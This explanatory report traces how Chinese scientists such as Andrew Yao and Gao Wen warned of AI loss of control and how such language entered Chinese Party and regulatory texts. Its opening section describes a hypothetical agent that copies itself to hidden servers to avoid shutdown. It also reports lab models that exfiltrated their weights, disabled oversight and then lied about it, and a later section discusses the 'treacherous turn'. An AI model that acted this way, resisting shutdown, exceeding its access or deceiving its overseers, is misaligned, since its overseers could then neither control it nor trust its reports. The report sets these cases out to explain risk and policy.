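# How Chinese scientists' warnings about frontier AI and loss of control reached official policy documents

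## What is loss-of-control risk, and which Chinese documents count as policy?

Since about 2020 a small group of senior Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars has warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. The most prominent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Similar language has since appeared in documents of the Chinese Communist Party and of China's AI regulators. Testing whether the scientists were responsible for that language requires care, because the key Chinese terms cover several different dangers, and because a Party resolution, a news report of a speech and a technical standard differ greatly in authority.

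### Loss of control, misuse and harmful content

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those expected next. A general-purpose system can write code, translate and answer scientific questions, whereas a face-recognition program does one job. Loss of control (in Chinese, *shikong* 失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

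Suppose a company puts an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, in charge of keeping a website online. The engineers notice it doing things they never asked for and switch it off. But the agent couldn't keep the website online if it were switched off, so it had already copied itself, without being told to, to rented machines the engineers don't know about. The copy keeps working there, and the engineers have no way to switch it off.

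Loss of control is hypothetical, though researchers have seen parts of it in laboratories. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a model that copied code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers after experimenters presented them as its own. Other models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that a real escape would need several such abilities working together over long periods, which systems did not yet have. They also noted that the length of task an agent can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a paper from October,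 still finds most components of the scenario only weakly plausible. Some experts take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control from governments, researchers and scientific meetings and found no common one. One main difference is whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves open whether they can regain it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly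 or impossible.

The Chinese term, *shikong*, is even looser. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of *shikong* for AI. Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote it, proposes that the term apply when a system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The second condition matches what the scientists fear, but the first is broad enough to include a navigation app that sends a driver down a closed road. Li was writing in December 2025, three months after the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework had used the word, so official drafters adopted it before Chinese scholars had agreed on a definition.

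Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person with a harmful aim gets the system to help, for instance with building a weapon, and the system does what the user asks. Bengio and colleagues file misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The two need different remedies. Removing weapons knowledge from training data hampers a terrorist but does little about an agent that evades shutdown. The two can overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. Chinese usage blurs the distinction further. The Tsinghua CISS glossary lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a kind of *shikong*. The phrase comes from the Framework, where it refers to extremists learning to make such weapons, which is misuse. Simply counting uses of *shikong* in official texts would therefore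 overstate how much officials had written about runaway AI.

Harmful content is another separate category, covering output that users or authorities object to because it is false, obscene, discriminatory or, in China, politically forbidden. A censor would consider it a failure if a chatbot discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but the provider could still retrain the chatbot or turn it off.

### One word for safety and security

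The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, gives a rule of thumb for telling them apart. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has a safety problem, while one that a hacker can take over has a security problem, which may soon become a safety problem too. Zhao also cites the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In English, the new name signalled a shift of mission towards national security and crime, but Chinese technical writing normally uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

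Loss of control belongs on the safety side of that line. But in Chinese policy, *anquan* also covers the policing of political content, as Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

The word 安全 in official titles can be translated as either "security" or "safety", and the choice changes what readers expect. In February 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document called 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, with the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* on its cover. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "Basic *Safety* Requirements" instead. In a note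 to a later draft standard with the same English title, CSET explained that it chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. "Security" suggests rules against hackers, while "safety" suggests rules against harm from the model itself. The risks in question also include objectionable content and discrimination, which neither title makes clear.

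The same doubt applies to an older slogan. In October 2018 Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary, said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Xinhua (2018), the state news agency, placed the remark directly after a call for precautions to secure "the people's interests and national security". Sheehan concludes from such contexts that leaders who used the phrase were thinking more of national security and sovereign control over the technology than of the technical safety of AI systems. "Controllable" can also refer to independence from foreign suppliers, who might cut China off. In the official summary of a 2025 meeting, in CSET's translation, Xi calls for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) AI alongside home-grown mastery of high-end chips and basic software. The slogan could cover a system that escapes its operators, but its appearance in a document is weak evidence that the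 drafters had such a system in mind.

### Who issues what, and with what force

Chinese policy texts differ in political authority and in legal force, and those with the most political authority have no legal force. The table lists them roughly in descending order of political authority.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it can make others do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | The Party's Central Committee | Gives ministries, legislators and local governments their tasks; puts no direct legal duty on companies | The reform resolution of July 2024 (the 2024 Decision) |
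| Leader's speech or Politburo readout | Usually Xinhua, reporting the General Secretary's words | Sets a direction that officials will not openly contradict; creates no legal duty | Readouts of October 2018 and April 2025 |
| Law | The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its standing committee | Binds companies, citizens and state bodies | Cybersecurity Law |
| Ministry rule | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other ministries, often jointly | Binds companies in its field, within the limits of the law | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
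| Recommended standard | The national standards authorities, from drafts by committees such as TC260 | Voluntary on paper; regulators can judge companies by it | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI |
| Framework or ethical norms | TC260 or an expert committee | Nothing directly; can shape later standards and rules | AI Safety Governance Framework |

A Party congress chooses the Central Committee's full members, about two hundred people, every five years. The Committee meets in sessions called plenums, and the third plenum of each term usually sets economic and social policy. The Politburo, which had 24 members when the Committee chose it in 2022, leads the Party between plenums. Both are Party bodies and do not pass laws, so a Central Committee decision does not bind companies as a statute does, but ministries treat it as an instruction.

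In December 2020 the Central Committee published an outline on the rule of law. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, it was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Binding rules on the algorithms followed in December 2021 and on deepfakes in November 2022. Sheehan also found that the CAC brought its favoured issues to the Central Committee and wrote the draft rules once the Committee had approved them. A line in a Party document may therefore be a regulator's own idea, now backed by the Central Committee's authority, which complicates any attempt to trace the line to a scientist.

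Speeches guide policy more loosely. The Politburo holds closed study sessions, at which an expert or official lectures the leaders and the General Secretary sums up. Xinhua's report, known as a readout, is the fullest public account of each of the two sessions on AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Sheehan describes Xi's role in AI rules up to 2023 as setting the direction and leaving the details to others. The 2018 slogan, for example, gave officials a goal but no method for reaching it.

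Laws have the greatest legal force, but the government has been slow to use them for AI. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced preparations for a general AI law. The government then delayed it in favor of incremental changes to existing rules (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). Legislators did amend the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to cover monitoring and assessing AI risks.

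Most of the duties that AI companies face come from further down the table. The CAC is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and it guides TC260's work. In July 2023 it and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI. Under Article 17, providers must pass a security (*anquan*) assessment and register with the regulator if their services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures state their goals in general terms, and TC260's document of February 2024 set a detailed standard for the assessment, as the European standards service SESEC explains. CSET's translation of that document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, shows that it is also a reference for regulators judging a service. The national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025. A company may lawfully depart from a recommended standard,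 but it has good reason to comply when officials use that standard to assess its product.

The Framework ranks a step lower. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it to the voluntary risk-management guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but says China's system is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster.

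### What the rules of 2021 to 2023 were about

China's first binding AI rules dealt mainly with what people see and read online. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps used software to choose the headlines. Platforms had to "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust lists of trending topics by hand to suit government priorities. The 2022 rules covered "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent had promoted as a milder name for deepfakes. They banned fake news and required labels on synthetic media and real-name registration of users. The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required chatbots to reflect "Core Socialist Values" and required both their training data and their answers to be "true and accurate". Scholars and companies objected that no language model could meet the accuracy requirement,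 and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) softened the final version.

The rules also gave delivery workers some protection from the algorithms that set their schedules, and gave users the right to switch recommendations off. Companies had to register their algorithms and assess their own *anquan*, but Sheehan finds that these assessments were meant to stop politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' economic and social rights. Singer and Sheehan write that until late 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control.

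A different idea did appear in one official text of the period, a set of non-binding ethical norms for AI published in September 2021 by an expert committee attached to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy who signed a paper on extreme risks from AI with Yao two years later.

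## Which scientists gave the warnings, and what did they say?

Seven people gave the most prominent warnings. Andrew Yao, Gao Wen, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen are computer scientists who have run large research institutes. Zeng Yi studies brain-inspired AI and its ethics, Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy, and Fu Ying is a former diplomat. Xue leads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, whose *Academic Members* page lists Yao, Gao and Zhang alongside Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed several of the warnings. All seven have called for precautions, but they differ over how soon the danger might arrive and whether development should stop.

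### Gao Wen and the 2021 paper

One of the earliest detailed arguments came from a group at Peking University. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle many kinds of intellectual task rather than just one. The last of the seven authors was Gao Wen, a dean at the university and director of a major AI laboratory. Gao sits on several government science advisory bodies and lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI.

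Sheehan calls *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* Gao's paper, but his co-author Huang Tiejun, also of Peking University, may have supplied as many of the ideas. Huang had been writing about a machine "superbrain" since 2015, and four of the paper's 23 references are to his work.

Liu and colleagues based their argument on an expectation that AGI would grow out of machines modelled closely on the brain. They thought the necessary brain research might be done within twenty years. They imagined a machine with something like consciousness and values of its own. It would obey people at first, but over time it would tend to make its own decisions.

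They then described three sources of danger. One is that people cannot see why a neural network gives the answer it does. Doctors can estimate from past results how often a brain-like computer's diagnoses are right, but they cannot fully trust a diagnosis unless they know which factors it was based on. Another is ordinary failure. A European rocket failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could handle, and a wrong assumption in trading software contributed to the Wall Street "flash crash".

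The remaining danger is self-improvement. According to the paper, engineers can control the first version of an AGI well, but that version may be able to design the rules of its own development much more efficiently than its makers can. Each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one, until it far exceeds human understanding. The paper illustrates when this would start with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape with harder tasks higher up, and a rising sea covers the tasks that computers can do. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. From then on, machines write the algorithms instead of people, and nobody can guarantee that those algorithms will stay reliable.

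Liu and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that developers could rely on testing an AGI before it became too powerful. First, a weak system obeys because people can control it, so its obedience is a poor guide to what it will do once it surpasses them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". Second, they compared the relationship between people and an AGI to that between a principal and an agent, such as an employer and an employee. Unlike a human employee, an AGI could use its own store of knowledge to work out different strategies for different situations, so good conduct in early tests would not show that it would be reliable later.

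They concluded that if an intelligence explosion occurred, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They did not predict that an explosion would happen, and "default" refers to the outcome if people take no effective precautions.

Their countermeasures fall into two stages. During research, they wanted developers to make models interpretable, so that people could find out how a model reaches its outputs, and to restrict the values it acts on. One network would learn values during training and guide a second network, which would choose actions. Engineers could not fully check the first network, so they would write explicit rules by hand to limit the second. Monitoring software would compare the system's behaviour with acceptable values and trigger an outside intervention to interrupt the system if it strayed from them. Common standards would cover model design, training methods,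 datasets and safety/security guarantees.

Once people were using AGI, its motives would matter most. The authors took four options from Bostrom:

- Developers could specify goals directly. The difficulty is precision, since a machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles.
- They could limit the system's ambitions, so that it keeps its own behaviour within a set range.
- They could start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, although its motives might change along the way.
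- They could specify a process by which the system works out its own standards.

The authors also hoped to give AGI human values, but thought this would require simulating an entire human brain, which has large problems of its own. They called for international cooperation and for training more specialists. Ultimately, they wanted an AGI that serves people passively and does not learn on its own initiative.

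Some of these remedies conflict with the diagnosis. If early tests cannot reveal how an AGI will behave later, monitoring its behaviour also offers limited protection, because a system that concealed its aims would look acceptable to the monitor. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is harsher, calling the paper "rather meandering" and conceptually confused. The paper treats "consciousness" in one place as a human-like capacity that developers should cultivate to make learning easier, and elsewhere as the quality that lets a machine escape control.

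Sheehan points out that researchers abroad had long debated the paper's main claims, but he thinks it mattered because of Gao's standing with both scientists and officials. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had also funded it under an advisory project on the safety/security and "autonomous and controllable" development of AI. The paper criticizes Chinese universities and companies for paying more attention to developing AI than to its safety/security.

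### Andrew Yao

Yao has been more outspoken than Gao. He was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua. There he set up the "Yao Class", a highly selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. He now heads Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. According to Sheehan, Yao began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023.

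Yao gave his starkest public warning in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent annual AI gathering. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech at length. Yao told the audience that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and asked whether they could be sure of living with it. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He expected great destruction, whether because of the nature of the computer or because of malicious people, so his warning covered misuse as well as loss of control.

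Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that his proposed remedy at the conference was "provably safe AGI", meaning systems that engineers can prove mathematically will not behave in certain harmful ways. Ordinary testing shows only that the behaviour did not occur in the test. Deciding what to prove is hard. Engineers can prove that a system never sends data to an outside server, but "acts as people would want" has no exact definition, and the problem of the machine told to make people smile would return.

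In June 2024, several weeks before the Shanghai speech, Xi Jinping sent Yao a public reply praising his scientific work. Yao had an international reputation and had come back from America to teach. The letter is good evidence that Yao was in favour and that his views would get a hearing, but it does not show that Xi shared his fears about AI.

Yao continued to give warnings afterwards. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes one he gave about large models shortly after CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, launched in February 2025. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, has an interest in finding allies like Yao in China. In October 2025 Yao signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and in April 2026 he went to London for the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS),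 a series for Chinese and Western scientists.

### Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the search and AI company, before becoming founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He spoke publicly about AI safety in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT's success had made the subject widely discussed in China. That May he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and in October he helped found IDAIS with Yao, Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

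Zhang, like Yao, joined the October 2025 call for a prohibition and went to the London meeting in April 2026. Their attention had shifted to attacks by people using AI, which was the meeting's theme. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants warned that within a year groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that only states now have. They also worried about biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* confirms that loss of control was still among their concerns.

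Xue Lan has the closest ties to the government. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Besides chairing the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, he runs the Tsinghua institute that advises on AI governance in China and abroad.

His proposals deal mainly with institutions. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, several Chinese organisations, including the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, released a report on AI safety as a "global public good". Xue was the lead drafter. A global public good is something that many countries can use at once and that private companies have too little reason to provide. The drafters wanted governments to pay for tools such as risk assessments and share them through an international network of safety institutions. A ministry could adopt this proposal without deciding whether Yao was right about extinction,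 since better tests would also help with more ordinary failures. Xue has since continued this work as one of the leaders of CnAISDA.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told the UN Security Council in a 2023 briefing on AI that advanced systems might pose a risk of human extinction. He also served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and belongs to China's national expert committee on AI governance, which Xue chaired. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety. Singer and colleagues compare the institute's role in the capital to that of a national AI safety institute.

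Zeng describes the danger much as the 2021 paper does. In the slides for his talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he raises the possibility that an AI able to evolve by itself might learn to exploit human limitations to reach its goal. But he proposes a different response, moving from preventing risks, which he calls passive, to "optimizing symbiosis", in which people and AGI would learn to live together. He keeps red lines in the plan but evidently does not think prohibitions alone will be enough. By 2025 he was also building another research network, an international one on AI development and governance. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chaired its launch and issued a joint statement (Beijing Normal University, 2025).

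### Fu Ying and Zhou Bowen

Fu Ying, a vice minister of foreign affairs before she headed Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, contributed mainly through diplomacy. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles that included making the technology "safe/secure and controllable". The phrase resembles Xi's 2018 slogan, and in both cases it is unclear whether the wording refers to runaway systems. Her centre has also held long-running talks with American think tanks about AI and national security. In February 2025, she argued in the *South China Morning Post* that cooperation on AI safety must rise above geopolitical interference.

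Zhou Bowen has the most direct influence over research. He worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade and led AI at the online retailer JD.com before becoming director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of China's most productive centres of safety research. At the July 2024 conference, his first public appearance as director, he called for safety and capability to advance together. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, along which each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Zhou says capability has run ahead. Neither axis has an agreed unit, however, so nobody can check whether a laboratory is on the line.

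Zhou and his colleagues sorted safety techniques into three layers. The lowest covers training that makes a model behave roughly as intended, the middle covers methods for examining and correcting the model, and the top covers methods by which the model checks its own actions against human values. More recently, Zhou has urged developers to move from making AI safe to "making safe AI", with safety designed in from the start. Logogram credits his laboratory with some of China's best evaluations of dangerous capabilities but doubts that its main example of this approach, the model SafeWork-R1, fits that description. Its developers trained it on worked examples of reasoning and then rewarded it for answers that a program could check, which is close to how other companies train their models.

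### The texts they signed together

Three joint texts carry most of the weight in English-language accounts of Chinese concern about AI. None has the signatures of all seven.

| Text | Date | What it proposes | Chinese signatories or authors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk* | May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Zhang, Zeng |
| "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" | October 2023; in the journal *Science*, May 2024 | Large technology companies should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety | Yao, Xue |
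| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Yao, Zhang |

The first, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. People with very different views could agree to it because it was so short, but for the same reason a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory feared. The statement does not mention loss of control or weapons designed with AI, either of which might lead to extinction.

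"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is far more specific. Yao and Xue wrote it with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that unchecked progress could lead to large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The version in *Science* refers to "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and treats large-scale misuse as a separate danger. It is therefore stronger evidence than any of the short statements that Yao and Xue were worried about loss of control in the strict sense.

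The paper identified areas of technical research needed for safety and proposed that major technology companies spend one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. For a company with a budget of 30 billion yuan, that would be 10 billion. An outsider with access to the company's accounts could check this, which is an advantage over Zhou's 45-degree line. But the target measures only spending, so a company could meet it by relabelling existing work on content filters as safety research. This would be especially easy in China, where the word *anquan* covers both content control and AI safety.

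The most radical demand came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The organisers' newsletter names Yao as a signatory, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names both Yao and Zhang. They were asking for more than Chinese policy offered, since the leadership regarded catching up with the United States in advanced AI as a top priority.

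The state press published similar caution, though. In February 2026 the state-run newspaper *China Daily* ran *Superintelligence development* (2026), headlined "Better slow than sorry". It warned that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have catastrophic results, and put safety first. *China Daily* publishes in English, largely for foreign readers, so the article is weaker evidence of what officials were discussing among themselves.

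Several of the seven also worked on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers on the interim version of May 2024. Zhang was again a senior adviser on the full report of January 2025, and Zeng sat on its expert advisory panel. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, was one of the writers. These roles let them see the evidence early and comment on drafts. The roles are weaker evidence of personal belief than a signature, because an adviser need not agree with everything in the final report.

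### Where they disagree

At the July 2024 conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Gao's position may be consistent with the 2021 paper, which tied AGI to advances in brain science that might take twenty years. Huang, his co-author, has given dates close to 2045 since 2015. That timetable would allow a long research programme, but if Yao is right about the urgency, restrictions may have to come before the research has succeeded. Even Gao's longer timetable gives little reason to wait, because the 2021 paper argues that testing may stop being informative once a system is clever enough to adapt its behaviour.

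They also disagree about whether to stop development. Yao and Zhang signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until people know how to control it. Zhou's 45-degree line allows capability to keep rising as long as safety rises with it, so the laboratory he directs could keep building advanced models. In 2023 Huang signed an open letter seeking a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. But he later said that the answer to a sharp spear was to build stronger shields, not to dull the spear. He called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that this would happen.

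Public statements in China need careful interpretation. Logogram notes that prominent scholars avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may also like to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists. The essay still rejects the idea that the warnings are a show for foreigners, because many of the speeches by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not publicized abroad. The statements can also be checked against the research the speakers' institutions produce. Zhou's laboratory produces a large share of China's safety research, while the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has produced comparatively little.

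## By what routes does a scientist's warning reach an official text?

A public warning has no official standing in China, however eminent the scientist. It can affect a policy text only if it reaches the people who draft one. An expert channel is any route by which a scientist's or scholar's view can reach these drafters. There are six main channels inside China, and only some leave evidence that an outsider can check.

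### Six channels inside China

| Channel | Who brings the expert in | What the expert controls | What officials control | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | A ministry or central office appoints the members | Much of the drafting | Membership, and whether binding rules follow | The committee's text, without individual authorship |
| State Council adviser | The premier appoints formal counsellors; officials consult other scholars informally | The advice | Whether to act on it or pass it on | The adviser's title, rarely the advice |
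| Lecture to leaders | The Party leadership chooses subject and lecturer | The explanation of the subject | The summing-up and the readout | The lecturer's name and an official summary |
| Internal memo | An office asks for one, or the author submits one through an institution | The argument | Who reads it and what instructions follow | Usually none |
| Drafting group | A regulator recruits specialists | Definitions and technical detail | The final wording | Agencies' names on a rule; drafters' names on a national standard |
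| Signed commentary | A regulator or state newspaper publishes it | Emphasis and examples | The text under discussion and the choice of commentator | The whole commentary |

Expert committees are one of the better-documented routes. The office responsible for China's national AI development plan set up an expert committee, chaired by Xue Lan, whose main task in 2019 was to draft the *Governance Principles for New Generation AI*. Its members took suggestions online, held repeated discussions and consulted outside parties, but their announcement doesn't record who proposed which sentence. The science ministry sometimes publishes experts' work directly. In February 2024 it published ethical guidelines for brain-computer interface research from the AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee.

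A ministry can also send a draft to higher authorities. Sheehan gives the example of a text on the ethics of science and technology, which the science ministry released as a draft in July 2021. The Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022, giving it far more authority than the ministry could.

The influence of individual advisers is harder to trace. Xue's role as an outside adviser to the State Council shows that he has access to senior officials, but not what he told them. Lectures are hard to trace too. When Gao Wen addressed the Politburo in 2018, the public learned his name and Xi's conclusions, but not what Gao said. Officials also help prepare these sessions. Gao's paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence came out three years later, so it is poor evidence of what he told the leaders.

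Internal memos, called *neican* (内参, "internal reference"), leave the least evidence. A scholar writes a short confidential paper, and a university, think tank or news agency sends it up to leaders. A leader who finds it useful may write an instruction on it, which lower-ranking officials must then follow. Outsiders usually hear of a memo only if the scholar's institution later publicizes the leader's response, so a scientist could have greatly influenced a text without any public sign of it.

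Experts sometimes publish related advice openly. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) recommended extending regulation in stages as the technology advanced, combining ethics, law and policy, and allowing relatively ample room for public discussion of AI safety. The article appeared under a strategic-study heading with the same theme as the project that funded Gao's paper on general intelligence. Officials could have read either paper in a journal, without a confidential memo.

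In a drafting group, experts work directly on the rules. The CAC often recruits them from think tanks under other ministries, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. It then brings in other ministries to sign the final rule, which gives them a stake in it and makes enforcement easier. Specialists may have had considerable influence in the early years because the CAC knew little about the technology. Its representatives reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details" when they first met companies about their algorithms, and the companies had to explain with metaphors. Contributors to the AI Safety Governance Framework also worked through this kind of channel.

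Signed commentaries come after a text is finished, so they cannot have influenced it, but they show how the authorities are content for people to interpret it. In April 2026, ten government departments issued a guideline on AI ethics reviews. The journalist Yao Yian's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) quotes an expert, Wei Yiming, who praised it as an improvement to the country's ethics system. Some commentaries are much bolder. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), describes one on the CAC's website that explained a principle in the second version of the Framework and wrote of risks to human survival and of AI "breaking loose". The CAC evidently did not object to the expression of such fears, since it published the commentary.

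### Sheehan's account of how rules take shape

Sheehan's 2023 study shows how these channels fit into rulemaking. He broke China's finished AI regulations into individual terms and requirements and traced each one to its origins. He describes rulemaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers.

The process usually starts with a change in the world, such as a new technology or a business practice that causes trouble. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine whether the leadership regards the change as a problem and which solutions it rules out. Within those limits, scholars, scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do, in a layer that Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, Party and state agencies compete to turn ideas into rules. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers several times.

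Officials were already working on the 2021 algorithm rules, and paying attention to the news, when academics and journalists documented how delivery companies' software pushed riders into dangerous schedules. The public outcry led to protections for delivery workers in the rules. Scientists worried about runaway AI might hope for similar influence, but they had a harder case to make because loss of control was a forecast, while the riders were already suffering.

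Sheehan found that debate about AI rules in China was unusually open, because the questions were technical and new and ministries had no long-held positions to defend. Academics benefited most from this openness. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape it in public. Chinese academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy. Andrew Yao's standing therefore counts for more in Beijing than a comparable professor's might in Washington.

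Companies still have influence, as Tencent's success with the term "deep synthesis" showed. Some work with academics. Alibaba, for example, wrote *Global AI Governance and China's Approach* with the Tsinghua institute that Xue leads, and they circulated the paper for comment. An official reading it could not easily separate the company's views from those of the scholars.

The model has two weaknesses as a guide to frontier AI. Sheehan built it mainly from rules about online content, the CAC's speciality, and he doubted that the CAC would keep its leading role once regulation moved to subjects such as frontier research. His method also starts with ideas that made it into regulations, so it can show where those ideas came from but gives little evidence of how many others officials ignored.

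### How the phrase "human control" began

Sheehan's method can also work on a single sentence. The Chinese phrase 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, meaning "ensure that AI is always under human control", appears in three important texts between 2021 and 2026. The wording is the same each time, but who is responsible for keeping control changes.

The expert committee did not use the phrase in its 2019 Principles. It called for AI to be "safe/secure and controllable" (安全可控), much as Xi had the year before. But in the last principle it also called for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced future AI, to "ensure that AI always develops in a direction beneficial to humanity" (确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展). So the committee was considering future systems before Yao and his colleagues made most of their public warnings.

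The phrase appeared in September 2021, when the committee published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*. It comes at the end of a norm headed "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). The same norm gives people the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction or suspend a system's operation at any time.

Sheehan regards the phrase as the first hint that concern about frontier AI was entering Chinese policy. The right to suspend a system supports his reading, because people could not exercise that right over an agent that evaded shutdown. But the right would apply equally to a bank customer who wants to speak to a clerk instead of a chatbot. The announcement of the Norms mentions concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. None of the 25 articles mentions general intelligence, self-improving machines or human extinction. The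 Norms were also weak as regulation, since they specify no means of enforcement or punishment, as CSET's translation points out.

### From ethical norms to Xi's speech

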